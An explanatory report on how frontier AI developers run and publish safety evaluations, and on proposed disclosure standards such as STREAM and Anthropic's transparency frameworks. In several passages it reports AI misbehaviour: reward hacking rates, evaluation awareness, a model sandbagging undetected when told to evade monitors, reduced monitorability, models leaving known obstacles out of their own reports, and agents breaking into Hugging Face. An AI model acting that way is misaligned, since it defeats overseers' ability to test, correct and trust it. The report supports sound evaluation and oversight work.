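# Shared public rules for disclosing AI safety evaluations, and the case for binding every developer to them

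## Safety evaluations and how their results are published today

A safety evaluation is a test of what harm an AI model could do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. They run these tests before releasing a model and sometimes bring in outside organisations to run more. When they release the model, they usually publish a document about the testing, called a system card, a model card or, more generally, a model report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes itself as a detailed account of the company's work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment.

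Each developer largely decides for itself what goes into its safety report. Evaluators told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that no standard governs how they work with the companies or what information their reports include. Since 2023, companies, evaluators and governments have put forward common rules, or transparency frameworks, for what safety information developers should disclose, when and to whom. Some carry penalties, but many do not. How much they could achieve depends on what the tests measure and who controls the results before publication.

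### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability test measures the most a model can do in some harmful field. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry document, developers generally run such tests after a model has learned to follow instructions and before they add safeguards. Testers may use tools, careful prompting and extra training to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A test with too little elicitation will understate what the model can do.

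The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about virus research and laboratory work, is a simple example of a safety evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, gave it to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in autumn 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score as about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. The model's score would mean little without the experts' score as a baseline. SecureBio counted only the questions the model answered and tested it with some safeguards switched off, so the score reflects what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get out of it. The score also doesn't show whether anyone could do harm with the answers. The Frontier Model Forum describes another design for testing that, the uplift study, in which one group of people works with the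 AI model and another with, say, web search alone, and the testers compare how far each group gets.

Tests of conduct measure what a model tends to do, whatever it is able to do. Gray Swan, a company that probes AI systems for weaknesses, looks for "reward hacking", where a model exploits a gap in the scoring of a task to get a high mark without doing the work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch story, gives a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two rival models did far worse: Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, had a rate of 62.8%, and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, one of 50.9%. Gray Swan says that it pays for these public assessments itself and keeps editorial control of them. (It has also worked with OpenAI on tests for a system card.)

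Finally, a test of safeguards can be as simple as sending a model requests it should refuse and counting the refusals. Developers tend to train the model to refuse and also run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Testers therefore often switch the classifiers off to see how well the model refuses on its own.

### From the test to the model report

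SecureBio ran a safeguard test of this kind on GPT-6.2 Astra and has published the dates. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, 2026. Four days later, SecureBio delivered preliminary findings that, with the classifiers off, an early variant of the model had refused only 2.1% of requests for help with one hazardous biological task, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio received updated configurations on November 6, and the new variant refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, the model had refused throughout, but SecureBio worried that users might get past the classifiers or that OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its own account on December 2.

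Outside testing is most useful when an evaluator finds a weakness and the developer fixes it before public release, as happened here. In the overview of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted refusals after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". thezvi quotes this line in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but it may not refer to SecureBio's finding. SecureBio published the 2.1% figure in a post fifteen days after the release.

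Like any developer, OpenAI had a choice at nearly every step of that path, starting with who gets to test and for how long. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. SecureBio disclosed that it got four and had cut the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern across the industry and argue that limited access, information and time make evaluations less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

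The developer also chooses which version of the model to test and which settings to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety evaluations run at the lowest level of reasoning effort and capability evaluations run at the highest. Both choices are reasonable, because most use happens at the low setting and the high setting gives an upper bound on ability. But readers learn less from those safety scores about how the model behaves when it reasons at length.

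Developers also choose which tests to use, and can change them between models. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI retired two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had scored close to full marks, added a new test of skill at reverse-engineering software, and changed the grading on another security test. It gave plausible reasons for each change. Still, every such change breaks a series of scores that outsiders could have used to compare models over time, and OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones.

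Developers decide how much of their evaluation results to publish. The safeguards section of the GPT-6 Astra card is a public summary of a longer internal report, which contains details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, such as information useful to attackers. OpenAI's leadership relied on the internal report when it judged the safeguards sufficient for launch, so the public cannot check that judgment against the evidence behind it. Developers do also publish unfavorable results. One of the seven points at the head of the GPT-6 Astra card is that the model's monitorability had fallen, meaning that overseers can tell less about what it is doing from its written reasoning. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI reported that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they described their own work.

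Developers also decide when to publish. Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI kept editing the card after the release, expanding the stated limitations of its conduct tests on September 9 and, on September 22, correcting health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Readers know about these edits because OpenAI keeps a change log.

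A developer's last decision is whether to release a model at all. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes its explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". Developers normally publish a model's report when they release the model, so the public may get little more than a remark like this about a model that is shelved.

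Anthropic's practice looks broadly similar. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how outside groups tested early snapshots of an Anthropic model and sent the company summaries of their first findings, so that its staff could reproduce them and compare them with internal results. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that developers do much of their testing internally.

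### What evaluators think a test can show

If a developer published everything about its safety evaluations, a reader would know which tests it ran, how it ran them, and what the results were. The people who run these tests are cautious about concluding much more than that.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure that results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concedes in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the measurement science is immature and that small differences in a prompt can produce large differences in a score. In a November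 13, 2026 paper reported by Business Standard, Anthropic argued that tests built on a single prompt and a refusal rate may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

Models may also recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Dan Selsam, a researcher at the company, has written that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. A related worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In adversarial tests where OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. These tests show that the model has this ability, but they provide little evidence of how often a model would use it unprompted.

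Scores can also overstate a model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one benchmark of hacking skill, but OpenAI cautioned that the figure might be inflated because the benchmark used old software flaws that may have appeared in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one it had memorized. To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

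Good news and bad news in a model report deserve different weight. If a model carries out a dangerous task under fair conditions, no later test can show that it lacks the ability. If it fails or behaves well, the reader learns only that this team did not see the problem with the effort and time it spent. OpenAI added much the same caveat to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, found that developers often test different things, and that when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings.

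The tests are still useful. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, considers evaluation results among the best evidence about the safety of models. Mallen thinks they already support one reassuring conclusion, that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Disclosure rules can make such evidence easier to check and compare, but it would still not prove that a model is safe.

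### Common, public and binding rules

Discussions of disclosure rules often fail to distinguish three properties, any one of which a set of rules can have without the other two. Rules are common if several companies follow the same ones, public if anyone can read them, and binding if a breach has some consequence beyond criticism, such as a contract claim, loss of membership or a legal penalty.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The rules they draft would be common to all three before any outsider had read them or any penalty existed. SecureBio has published the principles it follows in every assessment, but they apply only to SecureBio, which enforces them itself. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements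 that OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November 2026. One of the four, Apollo Research, has disclosed the main terms of its agreement, including OpenAI's right to request the redaction of confidential information. Such a contract binds both parties whether or not its terms are public, but it places no duty on any other developer.

Some agreements set shared, public rules but have no legal force. One is the Paris call for AI safety and security, backed by six governments and ten companies, whose signatories agree to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the call. The White House Accord of September 2026 is another such agreement.

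Common rules let outsiders compare developers, public rules let them notice a breach, and binding rules attach consequences to a breach. When companies announce that they have "agreed on standards", those standards may have only one of these three properties.

### Timeline

- July 2023: Seven American companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: Companies begin to publish safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
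- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at the AI Seoul Summit to publish such frameworks, and four more join them later.
- December 2025: The number of companies with a published framework stands at twelve.
- January 2026: A California law takes effect under which large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, explains.
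- May 2026: An update to the Hiroshima reporting framework appears alongside a G7 ministers' meeting, as noted in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
- Summer 2026: News breaks that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- September 3, 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability.
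- September 12, 2026: Sam Altman pledges that OpenAI will match Anthropic's promise to host embedded evaluators, outside testers with access like that of employees.
- September 18, 2026: More than 100 signatories set out terms for such arrangements in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).
- September 28, 2026: Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the model for the three companies' planned body is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers.
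- September 29, 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a continuation of self-regulation.
- October 12, 2026: Britain's AI Security Institute offers to help develop best practice and says that it does not seek to mandate requirements, in AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).
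- November 2026: California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- November 2026: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for common evaluation standards and shared limits on capability, as reported in Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه.آي» تقترح وضع سقف مشترك لقدرات الذكاء الاصطناعي لحين ضمان سلامته*.
- November 16, 2026: OpenAI signs its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.
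- Late November 2026: Several bipartisan bills for mandatory audits and testing are before the US Congress, and none has become law.
- December 3, 2026: The Accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

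## What a shared standard asks an evaluation report to contain

STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting safety evaluations, details what a developer should disclose about a test. Its authors, who include staff of the evaluators METR and SecureBio and of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), is limited to benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, on abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It does not fully cover uplift studies or red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

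STREAM contains 28 criteria in six groups. A grader gives a model report one point, half a point or nothing on each. A report earns half a point if it includes all the information the standard lists as a minimum, and a full point if it also includes all or most of a longer list. Some criteria are alternatives (one set applies when people mark the answers and another when software does), so no more than 23 would normally apply to a single test. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests independently only if it earns full points throughout.

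Graders count only what appears in the model report itself. If the creators of a benchmark published an expert baseline in their own paper, the developer earns nothing for it unless it repeats the figure. Graders also ignore the quality of the test. A developer could run a badly flawed test, describe it fully and get a perfect score, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. (Developers can keep dangerous details out of the public report without losing points, as long as an independent body sees those details and vouches for them.)

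### What the criteria cover

The first group of criteria concerns threat relevance, the link between a test and a way someone could cause harm. For partial credit, the developer must name the ability the test measures and the threat it relates to, including the kind of attacker and weapon. For full credit, it must also explain why the test is a good measure and disclose any major limitations. Without that explanation, readers may take a high score on a general biology quiz as a sign of danger, or a low score as reassurance.

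The developer must also state whether any score on the test would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges and say whether it set them before running the test. Often, a test can provide strong evidence in only one direction. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test rules out expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, but a score above 60% only means that the model needs more testing. The last criterion on threat relevance requires a sample question and answer, partly redacted if necessary, so that readers can see how hard the test is. For full credit, the developer must also say whether the sample is typical.

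Nine criteria cover how the developer built and marked the test. The developer must give the number of questions and, for full credit, explain how it chose them if it used only part of a longer test. It must describe the answer format, because a model can sometimes find the right option in a multiple-choice test from clues in the wording. For full credit, it must also disclose any departure from the test designer's recommended method. It must identify who wrote the answer key and, for full credit, any steps they took to check it, since mistakes in the key lower the score of a model that knows the right answers.

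If people graded the answers, the developer must describe their qualifications, their instructions, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how well they agreed. Stating that agreement was high earns half a point, but a full point requires a statistic. If another AI model graded the answers, the developer must name it, describe its instructions, and disclose whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts or another automated grader. Automated graders can favor models from their own family, so readers need to know which one the developer used. A developer that didn't make the comparison can still get full credit by explaining why.

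Three criteria deal with elicitation, because a low score may mean only that the testers used an early version, left safeguards on or made little effort. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that scores may also be low because testers gave a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. Under STREAM, the developer must state whether it tested the version it released. If it didn't, then for full credit it must also estimate how much the two versions differ in ability. It must list the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get around them, and for full credit it must show how hard the testers tried, for example in hours of work. Safeguards don't always lower a score. In one OpenAI model card, the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two tests.

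The developer must also describe how it prompted the model, the tools it provided and any scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in steps. Full credit requires much more detail here, including time and output limits, the settings that control randomness, the data used for any extra training and, if possible, sample prompts.

The developer must report a suitable summary statistic with a measure of uncertainty. For full credit, it must also explain why it chose that statistic and state how many times it ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most useful figures in most cases, because a model whose answers are harmless on average may still give a dangerous one. The developer must also report results under different test conditions or state that it tried none. The invented model in the STREAM paper averages 47.3% under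 standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets more computing resources and only the best of five attempts counts. Publishing only the 47.3% would give readers a poor idea of what the model can do.

If the baseline comes from people, the developer must report how many took part, their qualifications and scores, and the time and resources they had. Full credit also requires details of how the developer recruited and motivated them, the uncertainty in their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's. These details matter because "expert" can mean many things, and poorly motivated experts will set a low baseline that makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

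A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. For full credit, it must also support its explanation, perhaps with a rough cost estimate, and justify the alternative. McCaslin and colleagues are wary of comparisons with other models, because each new model can look like a small improvement on the last while the absolute level of ability becomes alarming.

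The last five criteria concern the developer's conclusions, and the developer can meet them once for all its tests. It must state how risky it thinks the model is, what it did in response, and which results would have changed its mind. For full credit, it must also explain how much each test counted and disclose whether it registered in advance which results would change its mind. Otherwise, a developer could see the score first and then pick a threshold that the model passes.

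The developer must then predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For full credit, it must give a reason for the prediction and a tentative estimate of when a model in the same family might reach a risk threshold. It must also disclose how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and full credit requires a rough figure. Finally, it must disclose whether anyone had notable doubts or disagreed, and a full point requires a summary of the disagreements and how the company handled them. Readers need this information to tell a careful judgment from a rushed or disputed one.

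The list is long, but a careful tester already has much of the required information. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that many criteria took only a few sentences. Their reporting template is three pages long.

### An example: a score of 62%

Suppose a developer reports only that its model scored 62% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Someone used to school exams might conclude that the model is mediocre.

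The developer then adds that the test had 100 questions. The model got 62 right, but it might have got a few more or fewer on another 100 questions of the same kind. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson formula, runs from about 52% to 71%, so a rival model that scored 66% on this test might be no better. With 1,000 questions and the same score, the interval would shrink to about 59% to 65%.

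Even this interval covers only the chance involved in which questions ended up on the test. It doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key or for a test that measures the wrong skill. In *New Report*, America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may also confuse different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

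Next, the developer discloses that human experts averaged 55%. The model no longer looks mediocre, since it performs at about expert level. But readers still can't conclude that it beats the experts, because the expert average lies inside the model's interval and has its own uncertainty, which could be large if only a few experts took the test.

The developer then describes the elicitation, in which the model had one attempt at each question, no internet access and its safeguards on. The model refused 12 questions, which the developer marked as wrong. Of the 88 questions it did answer, it got 62 right, or about 70%, with an interval of roughly 60% to 79%. The experts' 55% now falls outside the interval, which suggests that the model is better than the experts at the questions it was willing to answer. To be confident, a reader would want the experts' score on the same 88 questions, because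 the other 12 may have been unusually hard or easy.

The 62% score now looks more like a lower bound, because someone who got past the safeguards or gave the model a search tool might get a higher one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the general point that a claim about a model's capabilities, made without explaining how they were elicited, is only a claim about a testing configuration.

Finally, the developer discloses that it would have added stronger safeguards at a score of 65%, a threshold it set before the test. The model fell short by three questions. Its interval extends well past 65%, and it scored above 65% on the questions it answered. A reader could reasonably argue that the developer should have added the safeguards, or at least repeated the test in a way that avoided refusals. If the threshold had been 85%, the same results would have been much more reassuring, because even the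 interval that excludes refusals stops at 79%. If the developer had chosen 65% after seeing the score, a result below it would mean very little.

### How three model reports measured up

Developers' reports in 2025 gave more than a bare score but less than a full account. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from that spring. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to fit it.

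Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, so they were grading against their own standard. To keep the grades fair, for most tests two of them graded separately, and then all three met to settle any differences, usually by consensus and occasionally by majority vote. For lack of time, only one of them graded the Gemini report before the group reviewed it. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered objections before making the grades final. They still found some subjective judgment unavoidable.

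Together, the companies met many more of the tally's 23 criteria than any one of them did alone. Sixteen were met at least partially for some test in at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19.

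These gaps suggest that the companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another. For example, all three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals without a human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline without intervals.

Omitting expert scores could change what readers concluded. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look somewhat better than them. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

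The answer format made a similar difference for o3. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single correct option, and it reported a score of 59% for both o3 and an older model, o1, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended version, in which a model must identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could hardly have flagged the difference at the time, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report. OpenAI did clearly explain a format change it had made to another test.

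None of the three reports met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partially. They didn't include sample questions, give full details of elicitation or state concretely which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For instance, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or reason through a plan.

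Reed and colleagues suggest possible reasons for these gaps. Sample questions might reveal dangerous information or leak into the training data of later models, and details of elicitation might help attackers or have commercial value. Companies may also prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to fixed thresholds. Reed and colleagues suggest modest remedies. A company could black out part of one question, or give the full elicitation details to an outside body that confirms they are sound. It could also publish examples of results that would indicate a higher risk, while remaining free to change its mind. Anthropic was already publishing thresholds for individual tests, though it hadn't explained how it would combine them into an overall judgment.

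Three reports from one season are a small sample, and they came from companies that disclosed more than most. Some competitors had published no report for their flagship models, or too little about these tests to grade, so the industry as a whole was probably less transparent than the grades suggest.

Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed and called for similar checks of newer ones, but nobody appears to have published a STREAM assessment of a 2026 model report, so it is unclear whether the longer system cards of 2026 have filled the gaps. OpenAI's explanation of its changed tests in the GPT-6 Astra card is the kind of detail that earns credit under STREAM, but it doesn't show how the whole report would score.

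### A shorter list and an automated check

Government institutes have proposed a much shorter list. The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test AI, including institutes in France and Singapore. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), members of the network propose that evaluators of every kind state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

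STREAM's main omission is conflicts of interest. It requires developers to disclose the affiliations of the people who wrote or marked a test, but it has no criterion covering an evaluator's wider ties to the developer. Those ties matter when the developer decides who gets access to its models.

The institutes' list is less demanding in other respects, since it includes neither a human baseline nor the results that would have changed a decision. The developer in the example could have satisfied it without disclosing the experts' 55% or the threshold of 65%. The two agree closely on uncertainty. The network's members want confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. They illustrate this with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, which gives an interval of 74% to 89%. There may be no statistical reason to think a model that scores 87 is better.

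More detailed official guidance is still narrow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 31, 2026, proposes voluntary practices for benchmark testing. The network's own best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, and tests of agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

A person has to read a report closely to grade it against STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that looks for missing information automatically and on a far larger scale. The software gathers published scores from developers, leaderboards and other evaluators, matches the different names that sources use for the same model or test, and flags what is absent. The similarly named *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed a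 separate format.

The software also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH comes from the advanced portion of a 500-problem version, as reported by one outside company. Ghosh and colleagues chose to show readers the gaps without assigning grades or pass marks, and developers do not have to fill in every field.

The software covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers or the setting that controls randomness. Where developers and outside evaluators both reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of these details on average and the developers' records contained none. The typical benchmark had 10.7%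 of the documentation that Ghosh and colleagues looked for.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers could rarely check one source against another. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

These counts point to a serious problem, but some probably exaggerate it. The software records any detail it can't find in its sources as missing, even if the evaluator published it elsewhere. It had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, which may help explain the very low figure for documentation. The 5% cut-off also doesn't account for chance, which alone could move a score by more than that in the example above.

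The data cover benchmarks of all kinds, and safety tests may depend less than others on developers' own reporting. Only the developer had reported a score in 0.8% of cases for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents.

### The risk of fixing a standard too early

Some researchers who support standards worry about adopting rigid ones while the science is young. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) argue that standards for testing general-purpose AI could hold back better tests and might even do harm if they can't adapt. In the Canadian post, the network's members warn that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

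Good reporting rules could entrench weak tests. Benchmarks lose value as models approach full marks or as questions leak into training data, but they are easy to describe in a standard form, and STREAM already has a template for them. A developer can earn a high score by reporting an old benchmark thoroughly, but would get no credit under the first version of STREAM for spending the same money on an uplift study, even though McCaslin and colleagues think such studies can come closer to real-world risks. If regulators or journalists started to rank companies by these reporting scores, the companies would have a reason to keep running tests that no longer reveal much.

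The usual reply is that people can revise a standard. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM a starting point, expect to update it, and include preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. Ghosh and colleagues have set up a process for outsiders to propose changes to Evaluation Cards. Paskov and colleagues want a more permanent solution, in which a group of vetted independent researchers within the bodies the EU's AI Act created would keep evaluation standards up to date. Their proposal addresses a weakness in the other two, which depend on volunteers having the time and interest to continue.

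Every change to what developers must report also makes new reports harder to compare with old ones, just as OpenAI's changes to its tests did. A rule that names a particular benchmark or passing score will need frequent changes, and may keep a bad test in use in the meantime. A rule that developers must disclose the number of questions, the uncertainty, the elicitation and the point of comparison should last much longer, because readers will need those facts about almost any benchmark. It can also help expose a weak test, since a report with an expert baseline and scores for several models would show readers that the test had become too easy.

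## What the proposals ask companies to disclose beyond test results

Several proposals would have companies disclose whether they follow their own safety frameworks, which models their staff use internally, and how much risk remains with the safeguards on. A model report could describe every test perfectly and still leave out this information. Anthropic, which would have to follow the rules it suggested, published one of these proposals in July 2025.

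### Anthropic's 2025 proposal

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is a two-page outline for a law. The law would apply to companies developing frontier models, which lawmakers would identify by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, and it would exempt start-ups and other small companies. The outline contains no figures, but the accompanying post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), suggests cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

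Each covered company would have to write and follow a "secure development framework", which is essentially the safety framework several developers already publish, with required minimum contents. The company would have to name the models the framework covers, explain how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and describe how it can change the framework. It would also have to name a corporate officer responsible for compliance and explain how employees can raise concerns without retaliation. Before releasing a model, it would have to confirm separately that it has put the framework into practice.

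The definition of catastrophic risk covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that do significant harm by acting on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. It leaves out hacking by people who use a model, so a company could comply without testing for the hacking ability that put GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's framework.

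Under Anthropic's proposal, a company would publish its framework on its website and certify there that it complies. Whenever it released a new model or gave an existing one a substantial new capability, it would also publish a system card summarising the tests, the results and the safeguards that the framework required. STREAM calls for far more, whereas a company could probably satisfy Anthropic's clause with just a score and a sentence or two about how it ran the test.

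A company could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything whose release would materially compromise public safety or the model's security. It would have to identify each redaction and briefly justify it in the public version, but the proposal would not give outsiders access to the unredacted version.

The law would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, and a company would have 30 days to correct a violation.

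The ban on false statements is also meant to protect whistleblowers. An employee who reveals that a company has ignored its voluntary framework may be exposing only a broken promise, which existing whistleblower laws may not cover. If lying about the framework is illegal, that employee is reporting a legal violation. The ban would do less for an employee who thinks the framework is too weak, since a company can follow a weak framework and describe it honestly.

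Anthropic had an obvious interest in these rules. By its own account, the required framework resembled its existing policy and those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It would therefore have had little to change, while rivals that published less would have had more. It also argued against rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months, and proposing light rules can be a way to head off heavier ones. Still, one of its reasons for wanting a law holds up whoever offers it. Companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures as their models become more powerful, and Anthropic would have given up that freedom too. (California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, has since imposed similar duties.)

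Anthropic (2026) went much further the following June in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It added hacking and automated research to the list of risks and wanted companies to report serious safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. The framework would also prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers directly and scale penalties with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic now wrote that self-assessment was not enough and that every covered company should engage an independent evaluator. However, the duty to publish system cards became narrower, applying only to models on general release that were materially more capable than the company's earlier ones or had weaker safeguards.

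### What companies could share before training

Neither of Anthropic's proposals asks a company to announce a model before training it. But at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, details they could not publish. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight kinds of information a company could share before a training run starts.

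Four of the proposed disclosures describe the planned model: when training will begin and end, how much computing power it will use, what data it will draw on, and how capable the company expects the model to be, including whether it expects the model to approach a risk threshold. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and its performance, so officials could check these disclosures against one another. If a company predicted modest capabilities from an enormous training run, officials could ask why. The description of the data is also useful on its own, because training on biological sequences might give a model dangerous skills.

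Belfield doesn't settle who should receive these four items. Companies may consider them commercially sensitive, because they reveal costs and likely release dates. Publishing them would help outsiders as well as governments. Schools and retraining providers, for example, could prepare for a new model. He concludes each time that someone has to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

He is more definite about where training happens. The company would disclose the location, owner, energy source and capacity of its computing clusters. If publishing the full details would increase risk, it would give them only to governments. He doubts that companies can keep the largest sites secret for long, because satellites can often see their power supplies. The company would tell the public only that it considers its security sufficient to meet its commitments, but it could tell the government the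 exact security level and the measures behind it.

The company would also say which internal teams and outside organizations will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Belfield sees little reason to keep this from the public, since companies name their testers in system cards anyway. Publishing the plan would let readers compare it with what happened. If OpenAI had announced before training how few days SecureBio would get with GPT-6 Astra, critics could have objected while there was still time to extend the test.

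The eighth item is the only one about the training period. The company would explain in advance how it will watch for unexpected abilities and risks as the model develops. Belfield doesn't ask the company to report what it finds, so one that saw a dangerous ability emerge halfway through training could follow his list and say nothing until release.

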